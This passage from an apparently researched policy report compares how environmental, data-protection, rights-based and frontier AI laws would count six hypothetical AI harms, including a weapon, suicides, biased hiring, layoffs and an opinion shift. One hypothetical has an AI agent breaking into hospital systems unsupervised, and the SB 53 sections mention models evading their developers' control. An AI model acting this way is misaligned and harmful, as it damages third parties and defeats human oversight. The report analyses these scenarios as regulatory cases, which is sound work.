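States have their own review laws, which the federal repeal doesn't affect. *Bakersfield Citizens for Local Control v. City of Bakersfield* (2004), a California appeals court decision, shows how an economic harm can enter a review indirectly. Two companies planned shopping centres less than four miles apart, each with a Walmart Supercenter. The city reviewed them separately and approved both. A residents' group argued that the centres would draw away so much trade that existing shops would close and their empty buildings would decay. The city had dismissed this as an economic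 matter outside the scope of the review.

The court agreed that a shop closure isn't an environmental effect in itself, but said that a run of derelict buildings is. The group had produced evidence, including an economist's study, that the closures could lead to decay, so the city had to study the possibility. It also had to consider the two centres together, since they would compete with the same older shops. The court set aside the environmental reviews and the approvals.

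The causal chain in *Bakersfield* is fairly long. A shopping centre opens, shoppers switch to it, older shops lose money and close, nobody rents the premises, and the buildings deteriorate. Only the deterioration counts as a harm, and the closures matter because they lead to it. If new tenants had been likely to move in quickly, the shopkeepers and their staff would have lost just as much, but the city would have had no decay to study. The city therefore considers some economic losses because they can lead to physical decay, but it doesn't measure how much people lose.

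### Canada's wider list

Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 requires assessors to consider changes to the environment "or to health, social or economic conditions" when a major project, such as a large mine or pipeline, goes through a full assessment. Assessors can therefore count higher rents in a town near a mine without first showing that the rents will damage a building or a river. They still need a causal link, because the Act covers only changes that the project is likely to cause.

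In 2023, the Supreme Court of Canada found that the main part of the Act went beyond federal powers, partly because its wide scope let the government base decisions on effects that are for the provinces to regulate. Parliament amended the Act in 2024 to tie the final decision more closely to significant harms within federal jurisdiction, such as harm to fish or to the health, social or economic conditions of Indigenous peoples. A Canadian assessment can still study job losses in the wider population, but those losses alone usually can't stop a project.

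### The six cases by analogy

None of these laws requires anyone to assess an AI model. A data centre may need a review, but only as a building that uses land, water and power. The analogy below treats releasing a model as the proposed action and the developer as the agency. It drops the requirement of a change in the physical environment, which would exclude nearly all the cases, including most of the deaths. US frontier AI laws use their own causal term, "materially contribute", which doesn't come from environmental case law.

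The two opinions in *Seven County* reached the same result for a railway regulator with limited powers, but their reasoning leads to different results for an AI company, which can usually refuse to release a model for any reason.

| Case | Majority: is the harm part of the project itself? | Sotomayor: could the developer act to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Probably not | Yes |
| Intrusion | Yes | Yes |
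| Suicides | Probably | Yes |
| Hiring | No | Probably |
| Layoffs | No | Yes, but the link may be too remote |
| Opinion | Uncertain | Yes, but the link may be too remote |

The intrusion most easily meets the test for closeness of cause. Nobody directs the agent to attack the hospitals, so the damage is like pollution flowing downstream from the project. In the weapon case, a user chooses to make a pathogen and does the work, which looks like a separate project even though the developer could foresee it. Excluding the 200 deaths for that reason would be a poor fit for AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers. Under Sotomayor's approach, the deaths would count because the developer could train the model to refuse or keep it off the market.

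The suicides are closer to the direct impact that Brennan had in mind than the distress at Three Mile Island was. Residents there feared something that might happen, whereas the 60 users had long conversations with the product. A developer could still argue that each user's decision broke the chain of causation, but it couldn't attribute the conversations to somebody else's project.

The employers' screening tools look like separate projects, just as the refineries were separate from the railway. The developer still has some power to prevent the harm, for example by testing the model for age bias or restricting its use in hiring. How much power it has depends on whether the bias comes from the model or from how employers set up their tools.

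The layoffs follow from separate decisions by 200 employers, so they fail the majority's test. The developer could prevent its model from contributing by not selling it to those employers, but Sotomayor also accepted that an assessor can leave out avoidable effects if the causal link is weak enough. *Bakersfield* wouldn't help most of the workers either. The employers lay off an average of 150 people each, so there may be no visible decay unless many of the employers are in the same town. If they are, a Californian assessor might have to study the empty offices and shops, but still not the $1.89 billion in lost earnings.

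In the opinion case, the model's answers reach voters directly, without another company's project in between. But each voter also hears from friends, newspapers and candidates before making up her mind. A court would probably accept an assessor's decision to leave the effect out as too remote, given how much deference *Seven County* requires.

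## Rights and algorithmic impact assessments count by who is affected

In data protection and human rights assessments, assessors start with the people a system may affect and consider what could happen to them, whereas environmental reviewers start with a project and trace its effects. The harms counted in these rights-based assessments often include discrimination, lost income and loss of dignity, most of which product law leaves out. But each duty to assess applies only to particular organisations, which often do not include the company that trained the model.

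### Data protection assessments

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs how organisations use information about identifiable people. The duty to assess falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. If a bank scores loan applicants with software that another company hosts, the bank is the controller.

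Article 35 requires a controller to complete a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. New technology makes a high risk more likely. The article's examples include automated evaluations that lead to legal or similarly significant decisions about people, and large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records.

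The UK kept the rule after leaving the EU. The ICO, its data protection regulator, says in *When do we need to do a DPIA* that the risk can be of any significant physical, material or non-material harm to individuals. Recital 75 of the GDPR gives examples: discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, damage to reputation and "any other significant economic or social disadvantage". A refused mortgage can therefore count, even though it involves no injury or property damage.

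The harm must still come from the use of personal data. If a bank's software gives a customer the wrong credit score and she pays more interest as a result, her loss counts. If the bank closes her local branch, her lost time and extra travel don't count, even if the loss is just as large, because the closure doesn't involve her data.

The assessment must describe the planned use, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, estimate the risks and set out safeguards. If a high risk would remain, the controller has to consult the regulator before starting, and the regulator can forbid the plan. The GDPR doesn't require the controller to publish the assessment.

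AI developers are sometimes controllers themselves, for example when they run a public chatbot. When an employer uses a developer's model to sort job applications, the employer normally decides why and how to use the applicants' data, so the employer has the duty.

### Fundamental rights assessments under the AI Act

The EU AI Act adds an assessment that covers all fundamental rights, whether or not personal data is involved. It applies to some "high-risk" uses of AI, a category that includes hiring, education and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, deployers must carry out the assessment if they are public bodies or provide public services. Companies must also do so if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt.

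A public hospital that uses an AI tool to shortlist nurses would therefore have to assess the tool's effect on their rights, while a supermarket chain that uses the same tool to shortlist cashiers would not.

Before first use, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The deployer identifies these risks partly from information supplied by the system's provider, and it can reuse an assessment the provider has already made. It then sends the results to a regulator but doesn't need the regulator's approval. Public authorities must also enter a summary in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

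No deployer has this duty yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

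The Omnibus also lets deployers copy relevant parts of a data protection assessment into the fundamental rights assessment. This saves work, but a deployer that copies too much may overlook rights that have little to do with data, such as the right to strike.

Model developers have a smaller role under these rules. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but that provider may be a software firm that built a hiring tool on someone else's model. The model's developer must then agree in writing with the firm on what information and technical access it will provide. The Omnibus made breaches of this obligation subject to fines. The Act has separate rules for systemic risks from the most capable models.

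### A Canadian assessment, step by step

According to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025), federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as a visa or benefit decision.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out how the current version works. Departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover the system's likely effects on rights, equality, dignity, privacy, health, economic interests and ecosystems. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, gives one of four impact levels:

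| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give an example. An officer has to recalculate an unemployment benefit claim when new information about it arrives, which happens about 300,000 times a year. The department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that it could close the cases where the benefit would not change.

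The risk score was 30 points:

- 18 for the data, including 4 for using personal information and 4 for combining several sources
- 5 for the effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment, each rated "little to no impact", which scores 1 point
- 2 because the effects would be brief and reversible, at 1 point each
- 2 because the system would only partly automate the decision
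- 2 because service would suffer without the system
- 1 because the decision concerned social assistance

The department earned 29 mitigation points, too few for the 15% deduction, so the final score stayed at 30, which put the project at Level I. The department had used an earlier version of the questionnaire, but 30 of the current 169 points would be 18%, which is also Level I.

At this level the department didn't need a peer review, and the system could make decisions without direct human involvement. But the department had to publish a general explanation of how the system works. The department also described its own safeguards, including random manual checks.

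More than half of the points came from questions about the data, which do little to measure how much the system could hurt anyone. In the current version, the data questions still carry slightly more points than the impact questions (55 against 52). The department reported that the model was 90% accurate at identifying claims with no change. It described the worst case as a claimant who is owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model marks as unchanged, yet it gave economic harm the minimum score. A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score, which also makes the system look safer.

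The department answered no to the questionnaire's question about whether the project would have major effects on staff, "either in terms of their numbers or their roles". A yes would have added points for job loss, which few AI assessment regimes count as a harm in itself.

Scores from different versions are hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes another assessment of a benefits backlog system, which was rated Level II with only 27 points. The two versions must have had different maximum scores or cut-offs.

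### Two voluntary methods

ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard published in May 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can follow it. It covers when to start an assessment, whom to involve, how to record benefits and harms, and who should approve the result. It also recommends that assessors consider foreseeable misuse. But its recommendations are not legally binding, and each organisation sets its own thresholds for which uses need closer study.

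In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first study the system and its setting to find out whether the risks justify further work. They then consult the people the system may affect and rate each possible harm by how grave it is, how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and how likely it is. Finally, they draw up a plan to reduce the risks. HUDERIA supports the Council's treaty on AI, but countries that join the treaty can use a different method.

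An assessor can count almost any harm to people under either method. Companies can ignore both methods unless a law, a customer or a contract requires them to use one.

### Colorado gives up its impact assessments

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 focused on algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of traits such as age, race or disability. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to prevent it, and deployers had to assess their systems every year. A model that put a thousand people out of work would not have counted as discriminatory if the job losses fell evenly across protected groups.

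The state never enforced the Act. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). The AI company xAI challenged it in court, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, and the attorney general said he would not enforce the old law in the meantime. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new bill, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

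Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops both the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. As of December 2026, the new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

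The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person affected can ask for human review if it is commercially reasonable.

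Developers must tell deployers about a system's known risks and known harmful uses. They don't have to look for unknown ones, so a developer that tests less may have less to disclose. The law also excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and the developer has written a usage policy that forbids such use.

Discrimination is still unlawful under older statutes, and the new law requires courts to allocate fault between developer and deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented or marketed it. Neither company can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discriminatory acts. Developers of hiring tools therefore have some reason to test for bias, even though the law doesn't require it.

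### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. They aren't legally binding, but they apply to every company, including AI developers, and cover all internationally recognised human rights. Under the principles, a company should look for actual and potential harms to people, act on what it finds, check whether its actions worked and report on them. If it can't address all the harms at once, it should start with the most severe.

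How a company should respond to a harm depends on how it is connected to that harm. An employer that rejects applicants because they are over 50 causes discrimination, so it should stop and provide a remedy, such as compensation or a fresh review of the applications.

Suppose instead that a developer knowingly sells the employer a screening tool that is biased against older people. The employer makes the decisions, but the developer contributes to the harm. The developer should end its contribution, for example by fixing or withdrawing the tool. It should also use its leverage, meaning its influence over the employer, to reduce any remaining harm, and help provide a remedy.

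In a third version, the employer takes a general-purpose model and adds its own biased scoring rules, against the developer's instructions. The developer's product is directly linked to the discrimination through a business relationship, but the developer has neither caused the discrimination nor contributed to it. It doesn't have to provide a remedy itself, but it should use its leverage over the employer, perhaps by enforcing its contract, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

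The line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is blurry. John Ruggie, who led the drafting of the principles, saw the relations as a continuum. Where a company falls on it depends on how far it enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how it responded. A developer that keeps supplying the employer after credible complaints could therefore move from being linked to contributing.

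Under the Guiding Principles, a third party's decision changes what a company should do about a harm, but the company should still look for it. The majority in *Seven County* took a very different approach, in which a third party's separate project ended the assessor's duty to look.

### Do organisations complete, publish and act on them?

Organisations rarely publish their data protection assessments, so it is hard to know how many they complete. Regulators sometimes act when an assessment is poor. In October 2023, the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap over My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat that ran on OpenAI's technology. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks to users, particularly children. Snap revised its assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO accepted the new version and closed the case. Snap, which offered the chatbot to users, had to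 do the assessment even though OpenAI had trained the model.

Canadian departments must publish the results of their assessments. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a response to a parliamentary question, reported seven published assessments, and the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists others that the department released in 2025. Neither source gives the number of systems that should have been assessed, so the compliance rate is unknown.

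Publication at least lets outsiders check the reasoning. In the benefits example, the department had to explain why the effects on rights would be small, and separately why those on equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy would be. It gave the same paragraph both times, about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload, which mentions none of these subjects. The department completed the form but probably gave those two answers little thought.

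New York City offers better evidence on private employers. Since 2023, a city law has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audits from 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool largely replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell exempt employers from those ignoring the law.

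### The six cases under rights-based assessment

The Canadian questionnaire covers none of the six cases, because no federal department makes the decisions in them. The table compares the two EU assessments and the Guiding Principles.

| Case | Data protection assessment | Fundamental rights assessment (from December 2027) | UN Guiding Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
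| Intrusion | Only harm to people through their data | Doesn't count | Only harm to people |
| Suicides | Probably counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Hiring | Counts | Counts only for public bodies and providers of public services | Counts |
| Layoffs | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Uncertain |
| Opinion | Possibly, if the model uses voters' data to persuade them | Doesn't count | Uncertain |

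These assessments cover the hiring case far better than product or environmental law does. Screening 40,000 people with software is the kind of automated evaluation that Article 35 of the GDPR describes, and the GDPR lists discrimination among its harms. But the duty belongs to the employers. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so a bias that comes from the model could look like a minor anomaly. The developer is in the best position to notice the pattern, but neither EU assessment requires it to assess what happens to the applicants. The widest binding lists of harm often have this weakness because they apply to the deployer, which may not be able to examine or change the model.

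The suicides are an exception because the developer often runs the chatbot itself. It is then the controller of conversations that may reveal a user's state of mind, and physical harm counts. The chatbot produces each reply by processing what the user has typed, so the developer would have a weak argument if it claimed that the chatbot's replies caused the harm but its use of data did not.

In the weapon case, the 200 victims die without anyone using their personal data, and the person who makes the pathogen is very unlikely to file an assessment. Only the Guiding Principles clearly direct the developer to consider those deaths, as a threat to the right to life. The intrusions cost hospital groups $1.2 billion, but all three regimes protect people rather than organizations. Stolen patient records or interrupted treatment would count, at least under the Guiding Principles.

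The layoffs don't necessarily count under the GDPR, even though $63,000 in lost earnings is surely a significant economic disadvantage, because the workers lose their jobs when employers adopt a model, and that needn't involve the workers' data. If an employer used software to score its staff and choose whom to dismiss, it would have to assess the risk of choosing unfairly, but not the harm of losing the jobs. Under the Guiding Principles, the human right to work protects people from arbitrary dismissal but doesn't guarantee that a job will continue to exist. Employment law also gives some workers a right to notice.

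HUDERIA is the framework most likely to count the harm in the opinion case, because it covers harm to democracy directly and doesn't require an individual victim. The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections, but nobody in the case intends the model to shift votes. A developer using HUDERIA would have to consider the effect even without that intent, but no law requires developers to use it.

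## US frontier AI laws count by size of incident

Rights-based laws cover many kinds of harm but often place no duty on the company that trained the model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies directly to the developers of the most capable models, but it counts only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

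AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers choose their own tests and capability thresholds, but the Act defines the harms the tests address.

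### Five tests that a risk must pass

A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 only if it passes all of these tests:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
- More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or property damage and losses would exceed $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
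- In that incident, the model does something on a short list.

The list has three entries. The first is a model giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is a model carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, but only when it acts without meaningful human oversight. The third is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

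SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable", "material" or "incident", and it gives no minimum probability. "Materially contribute" is looser than the causal test in *Seven County*, where a third party's separate project broke the causal chain. Although a person will usually make the decision to release a biological weapon, SB 53 still counts the deaths if a model gave that person expert help. Because the Act covers storage and internal use, a developer also has to consider a model that thieves copy from its servers, or one that causes a disaster before release.

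The two size tests are alternatives, and a developer can't combine them, so an attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither test.

Human involvement matters differently for different entries on the list. The list covers a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen, but probably not one that helps a criminal plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, even if the damage reaches $5 billion, because a human is directing the attack. This gap is surprising given how much effort AI companies put into testing whether their models can help hackers.

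The threshold for reporting some incidents is lower. Developers generally have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", which includes any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A developer may therefore have to report a harm, such as one broken arm, that was far too small to appear in its catastrophic risk assessment.

### The express exclusions

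SB 53 also explicitly excludes some risks, including those from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). For example, if a model repeats a passage from a chemistry textbook, the risk from that passage doesn't count. This resembles OpenAI's "net new" test, but the baseline can't rise with each new model release, because a developer can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

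The Act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military uses of AI. A third exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion adds little because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

A fall in share value doesn't count either, because section 22757.16 excludes "the loss of value of equity" from damage to or loss of property. Suppose an unsupervised model attacks a bank, which spends $200 million replacing ruined systems while its shares lose $3 billion in value. Only the $200 million counts towards the threshold.

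### What happened to financial loss

The bill's definition was different in July 2025, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing that month. The casualty threshold was more than 100 people, and the money threshold was more than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property". Losses could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack as well as conducting one.

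"Rights in money" could plausibly cover a payment that a company was owed and never received. The enacted text refers only to property, which it defines as "tangible or intangible". An emptied bank account or a stolen patent file can probably still count, even without any physical damage. In that respect, SB 53 is wider than the economic loss rule in US product liability law. But a hospital's lost income during a week of cancelled operations is harder to describe as lost property.

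The Act doesn't settle whether financial losses other than share value count. A lawyer could argue that the legislature meant to include them because it excluded only share value by name. An opponent could reply that the legislature considered broader wording and dropped it. The second argument seems stronger for lost profits and wages. Future wages might not have counted even under the July wording, because most American employees have no right to next year's pay.

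### New York starts elsewhere and follows

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used its own term, "critical harm". The version the legislature passed in June 2025 defined this as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to rights in money or property. The model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention.

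That version also had a more detailed rule on causation. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's act was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. This is close to Justice Sotomayor's approach in *Seven County*, which gave weight to whether the assessor had the power to act.

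Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments, enacted in March 2026, replaced "critical harm" with a definition of "catastrophic risk" that follows California's. They take effect in January 2027.

| | SB 53 in July 2025 | RAISE Act as first passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
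| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion, rights in money or property | At least $1 billion, rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, property |
| Which losses to add together | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No single-incident rule | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting | Only as a crime without meaningful human intervention | Only without meaningful human oversight |

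The enacted text has a lower casualty threshold than the two earlier versions, so it is the only one that counts a weapon that kills 80 people. Most of the other differences make the enacted text narrower.

### The six cases under SB 53

The table assumes that a large frontier developer trained the model in each case.

| Case | Large enough in total? | One incident? | Listed conduct? | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
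| Weapon | Yes, 200 deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intrusion | Yes, $1.2 billion | No, $400 million each | Yes | No |
| Suicides | Yes, 60 deaths | No, one death each | Probably not | No |
| Hiring | No | No | No | No |
| Layoffs | Only if lost wages are property | No | No | No |
| Opinion | No | No | No | No |

The Act was written for cases like the weapon case. The 200 deaths are about four times the threshold, and they count if the model gave expert-level help that wasn't available in similar form outside AI models. The user's deliberate choice is hard to handle under product law and environmental law, but SB 53 addresses it directly.

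The intrusion doesn't meet the $1 billion threshold because the damage must come from a single incident. Each of the three attacks causes $400 million of damage, and the developer can't add them together to reach $1.2 billion. The countable damage from each attack might be even lower if part of the $400 million is lost income.

Under the July wording, one agent's attacks on three hospital groups could well have been a single course of conduct, in which case the $1.2 billion would have counted. SB 1047, a broader Californian bill from 2024, had a threshold of $500 million and expressly covered a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "incident", so someone could still argue that the three attacks are one incident under the enacted text, but the legislature's removal of "scheme, or course of conduct" weakens that argument.

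However, SB 53 defines a risk by what could happen. A developer that learns its agent broke into three hospital groups unsupervised has good reason to investigate whether the next attack could cost $1 billion, and that larger risk would count. But the developer probably wouldn't have to report the three attacks to the state, because they injured nobody and none of them reached the threshold.

The 60 suicides exceed the threshold of 50 only if the deaths are added together, and each happened separately after a different user's conversations. A chatbot that contributed to one death a day would be linked to 365 deaths a year without coming near the threshold. Even if 60 people had died on the same day, the developer could argue that the chatbot had done nothing on the list, which names only murder, assault, extortion and theft. Encouraging suicide is a separate crime in California.

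The layoffs cost workers $1.89 billion in earnings, nearly twice the threshold, but the losses come from separate decisions by 200 employers, averaging $9.45 million each. Selling a model that does support work also isn't listed conduct, so the layoffs wouldn't count even if one employer had dismissed everyone at once. The hiring and opinion cases involve no deaths, lost property or listed conduct.

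### Why lawmakers kept the scope narrow

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. The July analysis quotes the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the dilemma that measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. SB 53 was a compromise that imposed fewer duties and focused on making companies disclose what they do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the New York bill and one in Michigan made a similar shift from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047.

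Lawmakers narrowed the bill partly "to address opposition concerns", according to a list of changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) prepared for a September hearing. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and added the exclusions for public information, share value and federal activity. At that point Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further.

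Lawmakers also treated everyday AI harms as a separate subject. In another analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems, such as hiring tools, with frontier risks that were "speculative and remote" but potentially catastrophic. On that view, biased hiring can be harmful and still belong in a different law from SB 53. The argument is weaker for the suicides, which involve the frontier models themselves.

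Critics think the Act does too little even about the disasters it covers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls it a first step but argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". This objection concerns what developers must do about the harms that count, so adding more harms to the list wouldn't address it.

The boundary may also be hard to update. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine which companies the Act applies to, and recommend changes to the legislature. The Act schedules no review of the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the tests of 50 people, $1 billion and a single incident.

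### Federal proposals

Congress has not enacted a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals as of early December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

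The FRONTIER Act grew out of the part on frontier models in a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that part as a separate bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. The three hospital attacks might therefore have counted together under the draft.

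The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), restored the single-incident rule and copied California's numbers and exclusions, including the one for share value. Its main addition was help with a "cyber weapon", which would partly close the gap for models that assist human hackers. Developers would also have to report any loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, even if nobody was hurt.

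The July text also had a rule for how much risk is acceptable. A developer's safeguards would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Independent organisations would judge this for the biggest developers, a tier that the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) summarises as those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

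The definition limits which risks count in that comparison, but not which benefits. If 200 employers saved money by replacing 30,000 support workers with a model, an assessor could count the savings as a benefit. The workers' $1.89 billion in lost earnings wouldn't count as a risk, because it isn't a catastrophic one. An assessor could subtract the workers' losses from the employers' savings, but the definition doesn't require it.

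Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described its purpose broadly, mentioning threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and emergency powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Her description includes no threshold for deaths or dollars. It fits the weapon and the intrusions much better than the layoffs or the gradual shift in opinion, which are neither sudden nor easy to stop with an emergency order.

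Two other parts of the draft depend less on the size of an incident. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whether the damage is $400 million or $4,000. The intrusions seem to fit that description. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, without anyone first having to show that a model has caused a particular harm.

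Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The definition of harm matters even more under a licensing system than under SB 53, because it can determine whether a model is released as well as what its developer must disclose. An official who could consider only large single incidents could not refuse to approve a chatbot because of the 60 suicides.

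The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, so it doesn't legally require them to count any harm. Its first deadlines concern how companies organise their oversight, and the White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Unless the government lists the harms to look for, those auditors will probably start from the companies' own frameworks and the California definition.

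## EU rules start broad and name four systemic risks

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks", which it defines to include effects on fundamental rights and on "society as a whole". It sets no minimum number of deaths or euros for these harms. Many large developers follow a voluntary code that requires them to assess four named risks and search for others. Whether discrimination or job losses count depends on that search and on how the developer reads one phrase in the Act.

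### The definition in the Act

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- The impact comes either from the models' reach or from harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm can be actual or reasonably foreseeable.
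- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the many products that companies build on it.

The third condition is very broad, since reach alone can satisfy it. The first is much narrower and has caused most of the disagreement. The Act doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, so a developer can add up many small harms from the same model. It also gives no figure for a "significant" impact.

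The accompanying recital, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, gives examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes or to "public and economic security", and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. The recital also lists concerns from international discussions, such as weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "harmful bias and discrimination", but it doesn't mention employment. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and its reach.

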